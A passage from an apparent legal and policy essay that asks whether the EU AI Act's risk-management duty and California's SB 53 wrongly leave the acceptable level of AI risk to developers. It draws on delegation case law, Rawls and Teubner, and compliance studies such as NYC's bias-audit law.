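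Public bodies also have weaknesses. A report from Georgetown Law (2025) finds that regulators struggle to turn decisions such as "avoid deceiving consumers" into rules that work inside digital systems, and that these rules are sometimes out of date by the time they arrive. Orwat and colleagues concede that court rulings need a claimant, may take years and often depend too closely on one set of facts to guide anyone else. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that a new AI agency would help, because a handful of very rich companies with similar interests would have a strong incentive to try to capture it. They would rather add technical staff to the agencies that already oversee fields such as employment.

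These are reasons to improve the public bodies, and perhaps to let developers make the first proposal, but they do not show that a company weighing cost against harm in private is an adequate substitute. A slow court can still correct a bad decision, and voters can remove legislators who set the wrong level.

### What the law on private delegation forbids

Courts have long restricted governments' power to hand public authority to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal scheme that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners fix hours and wages for others in the industry. The Court objected especially to giving private companies the power to regulate competitors whose interests might conflict with their own. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law that let private boards propose prices but gave a public commission the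 final decision.

The leading European case on delegation is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies run a system of levies on scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not a broad discretion that amounted to making economic policy.

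In both cases a private body had power over other people's legal obligations. The small coal producer had to follow the working hours its larger rivals had agreed on, and the steel company had to pay the levy. A developer that sets its own acceptance criterion imposes no legal duty on anyone else. It decides how to run its own business, as it could before the law, but must now follow a procedure. Neither doctrine plausibly covers that. The *Meroni* argument fits standards bodies better, because other companies gain a legal presumption of compliance by following their standards, and Orwat and colleagues raise constitutional doubts about this.

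Critics could reply that the distinction is too formal, because an applicant rejected by a hiring tool has no more choice about its error rate than the small coal producer had about hours. That fairly describes power in practice, but courts would struggle to build a rule on it. A haulage company decides how often to check its lorries' brakes beyond the legal minimum, and other drivers bear the consequences. If every such decision counted as delegated public power, hardly any safety law that left room for judgement would survive.

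The answer would be different if a law made the developer's judgement binding on others. Kaminski notes that regulation sometimes blocks private claims, as in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where the US Supreme Court held that federal rules on medical devices overrode claims under state law. In that case a federal agency had at least reviewed the device. If Congress barred negligence claims against any AI developer that had followed its own framework, the company's chosen level of risk would determine what an injured stranger could recover. That would come much closer to what the Court rejected in *Carter*. SB 53 avoids this problem by preserving duties under other laws, and the AI Act does so by letting authorities act even against a system that complies with the Act.

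### Which version of the charge survives

The claim that legislatures unlawfully gave public power to private companies fails. In the EU, developers don't have the last word, because an authority can order changes to a system or remove it from the market. Under SB 53 they nearly do, because only a negligence suit could test the limit a company chose.

The unstated assumption also needs narrowing, since companies make harmless value judgements every day. A defensible version is that a decision needs public authority when it exposes people to a risk of serious harm that they have not agreed to and cannot easily avoid, and the person deciding gains from it. Choosing a chatbot's tone does not meet this test, but deciding how much risk to accept of a model helping someone cause an epidemic clearly does. So does deciding what error rate to accept in a tool that most employers in a region use.

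A more modest criticism of the legislatures remains. They had the authority to limit the risks that companies may impose on outsiders, but they let the companies, which have a financial interest in the answer, make the first and in practice usually the only judgement about how much risk is acceptable. In Article 9 and SB 53, they also gave no criterion for that judgement. The possibility of later review only partly answers this criticism, because harm may already have occurred and most decisions will never reach an authority.

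Other EU laws bring the public in earlier, which counts against the possible defence that nothing better was available. Ian Gauci, a technology lawyer in Malta, compares these laws with the AI Act in *The European Union's AI Settlement*. Under data-protection law, an organisation must consult the supervisory authority before going ahead with plans that still carry a high risk after all its safeguards. A developer whose project needs an environmental impact assessment must complete it before receiving consent, and the public can take part. Prior consultation would be slow and expensive for thousands of hiring tools, but much less so for the few companies that build the most capable models.

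The public can also take part in quite technical decisions. Mulligan and Bamberger ask how to build a regulatory system that "doesn't outsource policy decisions". They are writing partly in praise of the Biden administration, in which Mulligan served. They accept risk assessment as long as it takes account of the rights at stake in each setting, and the quoted phrase is not a judgment on the AI Act or SB 53. In one of their examples, the US Census Bureau had to decide how much to blur its statistics to protect people's privacy, given that more blurring makes the figures less useful. The Bureau published sample data produced with different versions of the method, so that people could see how each version changed the figures they cared about.

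A regulator could similarly ask the developer of a hiring tool to show how many qualified people from each group the tool would reject at each of several settings. Employers and applicants could then argue about which setting to use. This would give affected groups the say that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted for them. But applicants from the two groups might well want different settings, and a public body would still have to choose one.

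## The argument that procedure suits a society that disagrees about values

Defenders of the current rules doubt that a public body should choose the setting at all when reasonable people want different ones. They can agree with the critics that error rates and limits on risk are value choices, and still think the state should keep out of them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reasonable citizens disagree about values, and they will go on disagreeing.
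2. The state should not impose one contested view on everyone.
3. The law should therefore fix a fair procedure and leave the substance open.
4. A duty to manage risk is a procedure of this kind.

If all four premises are true, there is a good reason for Article 9 and SB 53 not to set a level of acceptable risk. Few people would deny the first premise, and surveys about AI find plenty of disagreement. The other three draw on political philosophy and legal theory that mostly predate AI regulation, and those theories give the argument less support than it needs.

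### Reasonable pluralism

The first two premises draw most on John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (expanded edition 2005, first published 1993). Rawls called the lasting disagreement about values among free and reasonable citizens "reasonable pluralism". People who think freely and honestly end up with different religions, philosophies and moral views, and Rawls regards this as the normal result of free institutions rather than a sign that some of them are ignorant or selfish. Two people can accept every figure in the hypothetical hiring system's test results and still disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates or equally reliable selections.

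Rawls then asks how citizens who disagree so deeply may use political power over one another. He offers a criterion of reciprocity, which requires anyone who proposes terms of cooperation to think it at least reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens. In his example, the sixteenth-century theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept Calvin's reasons.

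This criterion rules out forcing a religion on people, but not every law that some reasonable people oppose. Rawls holds that if officials and citizens argue in terms that others could reasonably accept, the majority's decision is legitimate law and binds those who think another law would have been better. Reasonable people disagree about the top rate of income tax, for example, without concluding that each taxpayer should set their own. On Rawls's account, a legislature that openly debated wrongful rejections would likewise be entitled to set a maximum rate for them, even though it would be imposing a contested view.

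Rawls also rejects the inference that a society that disagrees about values should settle only its procedures. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire had drawn that inference because he thought people with conflicting moral outlooks can share fair procedures but not much else. Rawls replies that every acceptable political view also has substance. It must list basic rights, liberties and opportunities, give them priority over claims about the general good, and ensure that all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms. He expects such a view to give a reasonable answer to nearly all fundamental political questions. On this account, a law may leave a developer some discretion within the limits set by people's rights, but the law itself must specify how much protection those rights give.

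Rawls separates broad doctrines, such as a religion, from a narrower set of political principles that people of every outlook might share. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that free reasoning produces just as much disagreement about politics as about those doctrines, and that all reasonable people agree on only a few, very abstract political points. He thinks the important distinction is between beliefs that reasonable people dispute and beliefs that they don't.

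This helps the defenders, because reasonable people dispute fairness measures even though a fairness measure is not a religion. But reasonable people also dispute procedures. The lawmakers who wrote to the Commission about the EU code, for instance, objected to who was deciding as well as to the result. If reasonable dispute is enough to disqualify a rule, it also disqualifies a rule that lets developers choose.

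A defender could answer that only coercion needs justification, and that a law leaving developers free coerces nobody. This works when the developer's choice affects only itself and willing customers, but it works badly for a hiring tool, because the applicant hasn't agreed to anything and may have nowhere else to apply. If a presumption of liberty protects people from interference by the state, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also cover risks that companies impose on them with the state's permission.

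### The danger of an official ideology

The best support for the second premise comes from what governments have done when they specified values for AI. China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical document from 2024 turns part of this into a test in which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. A Chinese citizen who rejects one-party rule can understand the reasons for these rules but could not reasonably accept them.

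In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion, which many Americans regard as a matter of fairness, as an example of the dogma to avoid. The order is far milder than the Chinese rules because it covers only government purchases, so developers can sell different models to everyone else. But officials still have to decide which views count as neutral, and the next administration may decide differently.

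A popular chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users, so an official line built into it could reach more people than any school textbook. That is a strong reason to keep governments from writing the parts of a model specification that deal with politics, religion or history, but a much weaker reason to stop them from limiting the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic. People of any faith or party could accept the reason for such a limit, even if they disagreed about where to set it. Discrimination in hiring is a harder case because opinions about it often follow party lines, but democracies have had laws against it for decades without telling employers what to believe.

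Leaving values to developers also does not keep the government out. Officials can privately pressure a few large companies, especially those that want public contracts, and outsiders may never hear about it. People can at least read a published rule and challenge it in court.

### Law that shapes how others decide

The third premise is close to an idea that the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner developed in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983). He argues that when lawmakers in the welfare state tried to prescribe results in areas such as education and welfare, their rules either had little effect or damaged the social relationships they were meant to help. He suggests a more modest alternative, reflexive law, which shapes how people and organisations decide without prescribing the decision. It does so through rules on organisation, procedure and the rights of those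 involved.

His clearest example is a disputed contract. Under formal law, a court checks only whether the parties genuinely agreed. Under substantive law, it examines the terms and changes those it considers unfair. Reflexive law is meant to make the bargaining fair beforehand, by evening out the parties' power and making them consider the effects on outsiders, and the court then accepts whatever they agree. Collective bargaining law partly works this way, because it governs how unions and employers negotiate but lets them set the wage.

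Applied to the hiring system, the three types would divide the decision differently, and Article 9 matches none of them exactly.

| Type of law | What it would do about the hiring system | Who would settle the rate of wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Enforce the contract between the developer and the employer | The developer and the employer |
| Substantive | Set a maximum rate | The legislature or a regulator |
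| Reflexive | Give applicants' representatives the test results and a right to negotiate | The developer, the employer and the applicants' representatives |
| Article 9 | Require the developer to run and document a process | The developer, unless an authority steps in |

Like reflexive law, Article 9 prescribes a process and leaves the result open. But Teubner's contract example depends on first correcting the imbalance between the parties, which Article 9 does not attempt. Teubner admits that the approach fails where inequalities of power and information persist despite the law's attempts to correct them, and he thinks consumer protection may be one such case. Job applicants are probably in a weaker position than consumers, because they do not buy the tool, usually do not know which one assessed them, and have no organisation to bargain for them.

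Teubner's writing on companies is more useful to the defenders. There he mainly wants structures inside the company that make it sensitive to how its decisions affect outsiders, so that the state has less need to intervene, rather than equal power or wider participation. A risk-management duty could do some of this, because it makes someone at the developer responsible for asking whom the product might hurt. But Teubner's structures must also force the company to deal with outside conflicts in its own decisions. Under an Article 9 process, a developer can identify a conflict between applicants and customers, record it properly and still resolve it in the customers' favour every time.

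Teubner also discusses laws that delegate public tasks to private or partly private bodies. The law may give people rights to take part, and the state monitors the results and changes the arrangement if the body is not accountable enough. The AI Act includes some of this supervision, but SB 53 includes much less.

Teubner called his theory a hypothesis that still needed strong empirical testing. Blankenburg replied in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* that, contrary to the theory, new procedures had repeatedly come with additional substantive rules instead of replacing existing ones. The AI Act fits this account fairly well. It introduced a risk-management duty together with a list of banned practices, and the 2026 amendment added two more bans before the duty had begun to apply. If procedure and substance usually grow together, lawmakers do not have to choose between a careful process and a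 limit on risk.

### Thin and thick procedures

The word "procedure" covers very different arrangements. Black's *Proceduralising regulation* (2001) distinguishes a thin version of regulating through procedures, based on a liberal model of democracy, from a thick version, based on deliberative models such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's. Under a thin procedure, people start with the interests they already have and reach a result by voting or bargaining under fair rules. Under a thick procedure, they must also give each other reasons and be willing to change their minds.

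Suppose a regulator used one of these procedures to choose the error rate for hiring tools. A thin procedure might give employers and applicants' groups an equal number of votes. A thick one might bring them together for several days to review the test results, explain what each side finds unfair, and look for a rate that both could defend.

Black doubts that bringing people together is enough, because they may argue in such different ways that they cannot really communicate. An engineer may talk about false negative rates while a rejected applicant describes being ignored for a year. Someone may have to translate between them or help resolve the dispute, and Black leaves open whether regulators can or should do this. So a thick procedure would be slow and might fail. Still, both thin and thick procedures let people participate in a decision, but Article 9, SB 53 and the EU code do not require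 developers to let the public participate in theirs.

### The practical case for flexible rules

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made a practical argument for management-based rules that is easy to mistake for the argument from disagreement. Their *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which drew on fields such as food safety, concluded that these rules are most useful where firms differ too much for one prescribed technique to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the results.

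Coglianese and Crum think AI is such a field. AI tools differ in their purpose, design and training data, and developers keep changing them. In 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. In London, a coroner found that social media had contributed to the death of a 14-year-old girl. Platforms had recommended posts about self-harm to her. It is hard to imagine one technical rule that would have prevented both deaths.

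Similar models can cause different problems even within one company. Coglianese's article in The Regulatory Review cites Meta, which can use image classifiers to detect harmful content or to recommend posts. A detection mistake might remove a lawful photograph, while a recommendation mistake might show someone a photograph that doesn't interest them. Meta's engineers are better placed than any regulator to foresee such mistakes.

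This is a good argument for letting developers choose their techniques, but it does not depend on reasonable pluralism. It works best when everyone shares the same values. Almost everyone wants to avoid salmonella in their food, so a food regulator can let each factory find its own way of preventing it. The subtitle of Coglianese and Lazer's article refers to achieving "public goals", which presupposes that such goals exist.

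Coglianese and Crum make a similar assumption about AI. They describe three ways a tool can go wrong: the developer may have harmful goals, the developer may share the regulator's goals but train the tool badly, or the tool may act against the wishes of both. A regulator can tell the first problem from the second only if it has a goal of its own. For a social media algorithm, they suggest asking whether it only maximises viewing time or balances several values in line with "overall social welfare". People who disagree about values will also disagree about what social welfare is, and a flexible rule does not specify whose view the regulator should use.

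The variety of AI affects value choices in that no single legal limit would suit every system. That is a reason for medical and employment regulators to set different limits, but not for developers to set them. The speed of change also matters less for value choices, because a new model may make last year's safety test obsolete without changing how many deaths people are prepared to risk.

Governments can sometimes write measurable rules about values. The Chinese refusal test is quite precise, because the authorities were willing to decide which answers were wrong. Democratic governments have good reasons not to copy it, but those reasons are political disagreement and the danger of censorship, which are not part of the engineering argument.

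### A process inside a company

The fourth premise is the weakest. A fair procedure helps people who disagree because each of them has a part in it. Someone who loses a vote can accept the result partly because their vote counted as much as anyone else's, and someone who loses a lawsuit has at least been heard by a judge with no stake in it. If two neighbours disagree about the height of a hedge, a law could tell the hedge's owner to consider the matter carefully, write down some reasons and then decide. The other neighbour would be unlikely to consider this procedure fair, because it gives them no part in the decision.

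Risk management inside a developer is closer to the owner's deliberation than to a vote. Engineers, lawyers and managers may argue seriously about how much risk to accept, and the documented process probably improves their decision, but they all work for the company that will sell the product. Rawls described deliberation among citizens with equal standing and worried that large campaign contributions let corporate interests distort it, so he would not have regarded a meeting of one corporation's staff as a substitute.

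When the law leaves a question to companies, citizens have a say in it only if they can choose between the companies' answers, contest them or help make them. How far they can do so depends a good deal on the decision.

Letting users choose between models can work quite well for ordinary chatbot behaviour. A user who dislikes evasive answers about politics can switch to a model that gives frank ones, and competing developers may serve people with different values better than a single official specification would. Rawls supports this view in that he does not expect churches, universities and other private associations to give reasons that every citizen could share, as long as they obey the law. A developer could plausibly ask for similar freedom over its model's tone. But this argument depends on users having a real choice of products, and there are only a few leading developers. If all their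 models give the same cautious answer, perhaps because the developers fear the same bad headlines, users who want something else have no alternative.

The employer chooses the hiring tool, but the applicant bears the consequences of its mistakes. Competition between developers may therefore give employers what they want while doing little for applicants. Applicants have some rights to contest a decision, but these do not cover the tool's error rate.

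People outside a company have little choice about the catastrophic risks it accepts. In the earlier example, signatory A accepts a hundred times as much risk of a mass-casualty attack as signatory B. Someone who prefers B's caution can buy B's model but is still just as exposed to the risk from A's. Competition between developers therefore does not accommodate different values about catastrophic risk, because the least cautious developer largely determines the risk for everyone.

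The defenders' better reply is that elected lawmakers decided to leave these choices to developers and can take them back. This answers much of the criticism, because a majority that may legitimately set a limit on risk may also legitimately wait until it knows enough to set one. The EU showed in 2026 that it can amend the AI Act within two years of adopting it, although it did not change the wording of Article 9.

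But this reply replaces the original argument, that the state must stay neutral, with an appeal to the authority of an elected majority, which could equally well have set the limit itself. The reply also depends on lawmakers knowing what developers have decided. SB 53 helps more with this than Article 9 or the EU code, because it requires developers to publish their frameworks.

### Regulatory markets

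Some scholars have tried to keep developers' expertise while returning more of the choice of values to the public. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments decide what regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve it. Both had ties to companies that such a system would cover. Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations, and Clark worked at Anthropic.

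Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good AI rules, while companies and standards bodies lack the democratic authority to make choices about values. Engineers could safely write standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but a standard on bias in hiring requires choices about values on which people disagree. Hadfield and Clark objected that the draft AI Act made no policy choice about what risk was acceptable. They contrast it with the EU's Digital Markets Act, in which elected lawmakers chose, rightly or wrongly, to bar the largest platforms from ranking their own products above their rivals'.

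Under their proposal, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods could keep cars below that rate. Each car company would have to hire one of them. The regulator might collect data from the cars, use machine learning to detect dangerous behaviour, and require changes to the software. Companies could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but not to one that allowed more accidents, because all of them would have to meet the same target. The government would check the results and could suspend or revoke a licence. It might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

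This design conflicts with the third premise, since the government decides the substance and leaves the method open. For the hiring system, the government might require that no tool wrongly reject more than 10% of the qualified applicants in any group. The developer in the example, whose system rejects 20%, would have to improve or withdraw it.

As Coglianese pointed out about performance rules, somebody has to state the result precisely enough to measure. Hadfield and Clark also allow governments to set principles, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate or a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable" effect on protected groups. The private regulator would then have to decide what is reasonable or unjustifiable, which would move the value choice from the developer to a company the developer pays. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and cite the credit rating agencies, whose ratings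 failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis.

Their proposal suits cars better than it suits the most capable models. They concede that two or three companies could not support competing regulators, and only a few companies build such models. Results are also hard to measure when disasters are rare. Suppose one private regulator oversees ten developers at signatory A's limit, and another oversees ten at signatory B's. After a decade, most likely neither group would have had a disaster, even though one regulator had allowed a hundred times as much risk. The government would have to judge the regulators by tests and estimates, much as the AI Office judges developers now.

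### Disclosure of ethical choices

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, make a different proposal in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024). They prefer European standards for the AI Act that specify the tests a developer must run and the results it must publish. The people with a legitimate claim to decide in each setting could then choose for themselves what words like "fairness" require. Standards bodies lack the democratic authority to make that choice. They could adopt whatever consensus already exists, but where there is little, the standard would look reassuring while developers or users made the real decision.

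The developer of the hiring system would have to publish its error rates for both groups, perhaps at several settings, and would have less freedom to choose flattering figures. An employer could compare products and pick a setting. This allows for disagreement better than Article 9 does, because a hospital in one country and a bank in another could reach different answers, each knowing what it had chosen. It also needs no official theory of fairness. Somebody still has to decide which tests are compulsory, though, and a standard that requires error rates but not selection rates will direct attention to error rates.

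SB 53 also relies on disclosure, but a company publishes its framework after deciding how much risk to accept, and readers can only criticise it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt want disclosure to inform people who still have a decision to make. The draft standard for Article 9 does not set an acceptable level of risk, as they would wish, but it leaves that decision to the developer, whose discretion they want to limit.

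Disclosure only helps if the people who receive the information have some power to act on it. In Germany, a works council elected by employees must agree to an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, even if the employer uses AI to draw them up. A council that knew the hiring tool's error rates could refuse a setting that rejected too many qualified people from one group. But the council represents current staff, who may care less about rejected applicants. The risk of a mass-casualty attack is harder to handle locally, because no employer or works council can accept or refuse that risk for the people an attack would affect, many of whom live outside the country where the developer publishes its results.

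## Studies of how organisations carry out such duties

These rules leave much to companies, and how much that matters depends partly on what companies do with them. Article 9's duties begin in December 2027, so nobody can yet observe how companies carry them out. But researchers have asked AI developers how they currently judge risks, and others have studied older laws that required polluters, employers and online platforms to follow a process. Critics would expect these organisations to have replaced the law's aims with their own, while defenders would expect the process to have changed what they did.

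### What AI developers assess at present

For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked people who build and use AI in high-risk areas how they deal with risks to rights. Researchers conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. They spoke to 11 developers, 10 organisations that use AI systems, 5 that do both, and 12 experts. The systems concerned asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

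FRA found that none of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. They knew little about which rights, other than privacy and non-discrimination, their systems might affect. Nobody interviewed about recruitment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, and nobody interviewed about policing mentioned the presumption of innocence, although one of the systems estimates whether a complaint to the police is false.

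Finding a problem did not always lead to action. One employer measured gender and age bias in its recruitment system, which raised awareness but produced no new process or policy. A developer told the researchers that its customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to prompt internal guidelines.

Whether an assessment finds bias can depend on what the assessor decides to test, as in the case of a system for assessing prisoners. An organisation using the system said two audits had found no bias related to the system's variables, while an expert said it seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. Both statements could be true, because an audit of the recorded variables can miss bias against a group that the system does not record.

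These findings only partly support the critics. They suggest ignorance more often than a deliberate preference for profit, and some organisations did make an effort to respect rights. One education company built its own data set to represent neglected groups better, although existing data would have been cheaper. A recruitment developer asked about bias, "What is acceptable and how to measure it?", the question Article 9 leaves open.

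The interviews also give the defenders some support. European law has required impact assessments for risky uses of personal data since 2018, and data protection is what these organisations assess most. Legal duties therefore seem to direct organisations' attention, though here it did not spread to other rights. FRA also found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 research, but not necessarily better assessments.

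The sample is too small to represent the industry, and FRA kept the interviewees anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their accounts. More importantly, the interviews took place before Article 9 applied or official guidance existed, so they describe developers' existing habits but cannot show whether the new duty will change them. They also provide little evidence about the companies that build the most capable models, which have more specialised safety staff and worry about different harms.

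### Pollution plans in fourteen US states

The defenders' best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the early 1980s many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and by the end of the decade campaigners seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how industry negotiated a planning law instead.

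Under the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, a firm must study how it uses toxic chemicals, write a plan to use less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify that the plan meets the act's criteria. The firm doesn't have to follow its plan or reach any target. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to follow their frameworks.

Fourteen states adopted laws of this type. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in toxic releases between plants that had to plan and plants that did not. Comparing changes meant that a state could not look successful merely because its plants had always been cleaner. Plants with a planning duty reduced their releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source, even though a firm can obey such a law by writing a good plan and then ignoring it.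 In an early presentation of the results, Bennear put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds.

The comparison is limited because states chose whether to pass these laws, and the campaigners who won them in places like Massachusetts might have pushed local firms to clean up anyway. The figures also come from the firms' own reports. If a plant must report a chemical once it uses 10,000 pounds a year, it could cut its use from 10,500 to 9,900 pounds, and its recorded releases would drop to zero while its real releases hardly changed.

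In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a report on the wider research project, Stavins and Miller estimate that reporting thresholds may account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. That figure applies to the total decline in one state, so it would be wrong to subtract it from Bennear's result. But some of the apparent improvement may still be an effect of the thresholds.

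According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can make reported pollution releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Anyone who judges SB 53 by its incident reports will face the same problem, because a rise in reports could mean that models have become more dangerous or only that developers have started looking harder for incidents.

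Evidence from food safety also supports planning duties. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after US rules required producers to plan for hazards, though they add that good results are never guaranteed. The evidence on environmental management systems, which companies often adopt voluntarily, is more mixed. Coglianese and Nash think most of it is favourable. But in one British study, sites with such systems kept better records and trained more workers without having fewer accidents, so an inspector who looked only at the records would have thought those sites safer.

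Pollution planning may have worked partly because chemicals cost money. A manager who has to trace every solvent through the plant may discover waste, and reducing it helps the firm as well as the neighbours. Some AI risks are similar, since a developer that finds its chatbot insulting customers will want to fix it even without a mandate. But in the earlier hiring example, a €50,000 human review would rescue 60 qualified applicants a year and bring the employer almost nothing. The developer could plan conscientiously, discover this, and still leave the review out.

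There is also a gap between the theory and the evidence. Coglianese and Lazer favour planning rules where firms differ greatly and the risk is hard to measure, as do Stavins and Miller. But Bennear needed plants' reports of their releases, in pounds, to show that the rules worked.

### Employers and anti-discrimination law

Discrimination is much harder to measure than pollution, and here the evidence favours the critics. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not specify how employers should comply. Many responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how these structures affected the law.

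In a 1993 study, Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside organisations. The handlers tended to treat the complaints as ordinary management problems and to try to restore smooth working relations. If a woman complained that her supervisor kept passing her over for promotion, for example, a handler might see a personality clash and move her to another team. The move might help her, but nobody would have decided whether the company had discriminated.

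*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and four colleagues, examined how judges treated employers' structures, such as complaint procedures, in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Some judges merely mentioned a structure, while others treated it as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred. The researchers were most worried by judges who treated a structure as relevant without examining whether it was adequate. They called this deference and found that it became more common over time. It was most likely when the worker had little power and when the judge had to rule on something that could not be observed directly.

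In two 1998 sexual harassment cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave complaint procedures a formal role. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if it shows that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the behaviour, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the protection it offered. This defence is not available if the harassment led to a dismissal or similar action against the worker. The defence gives employers a good reason to set up a complaint procedure, but a judge who does not ask whether the procedure works may reward an employer for one that exists only on paper.

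Edelman's evidence comes from written judicial opinions, which most disputes never reach, and the cases that do are unusual. The sample ends in 1999. It also shows what judges accepted but not how much discrimination took place, so judges may have been right to trust some of the structures.

This research is still a serious warning for AI law. The Civil Rights Act banned a result, and employers managed to shift some of the courts' attention to process. Article 9 and SB 53 start with process, so a developer has to do less to keep courts focused on it. The conditions that made judges defer are also present in AI cases. A rejected applicant has little power, and a court cannot directly observe whether a hiring tool treats equally qualified people alike, or how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

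The danger is greatest in a negligence suit, which is the only way to test a developer's risk limit under current California law. A judge who found the technical evidence confusing could easily treat a developer's careful compliance with its published framework as proof of reasonable care. No court has done so yet, and a judge could equally well use the framework to show that the developer knew of a danger and accepted it.

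### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to avoid the problem of measurement by writing a measure into the law. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer's main duties are to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or gives them high scores.

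The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The hypothetical hiring system selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so B's impact ratio is 0.4. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may be discriminatory. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it would allow an employer to publish the 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the employer might face a lawsuit under other laws.

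The city therefore chose what to measure, which Article 9 does not do, but left employers to decide what result was good enough. It also largely let them decide whether the law applied to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software on the same kind of applicants, one may need an audit and the other may not, depending on how much weight each gives the score.

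For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered, or have sent their notices by email. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit or notice is lawful.

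Across 13 distinct published audit reports, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. These results looked reassuring, but an employer with a bad result had an obvious reason not to publish it. The researchers calculated that a company that ignored the law risked at most $547,500 a year in penalties, while a discrimination case based on its own figures could cost much more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, published by employers, software vendors and auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to handle applications, according to an industry report. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which removed the record of any change.

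The audits that did exist often lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. It also selects 25 of 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If those applicants were all women, the ratio would be 0.67. After allowing for missing data of this kind, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule.

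Public enforcement did little to fill these gaps. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's agency had found one. The agency was poorly equipped to find more because it relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know which tool assessed them or whether the law covers that tool.

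New York's experience suggests that a measurable harm and an outside auditor are not enough. It is also directly relevant to Article 6 of the AI Act, which lets a developer decide that its recruitment tool poses no significant risk. FRA's interviewees sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk, so even honest developers seem likely to make mistakes. But a developer that claims this exemption must register the system, so an EU authority could start with that list, whereas New York's agency had nothing similar. The AI Act also puts its main duties on the developer, while New York's law puts them on employers, who usually rent the software and may be unable to show an auditor how it works.

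### Risk assessments by online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the existing law most similar to the code for general-purpose models. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. Like the AI code, the DSA lists broad types of harm but does not set an acceptable level for each.

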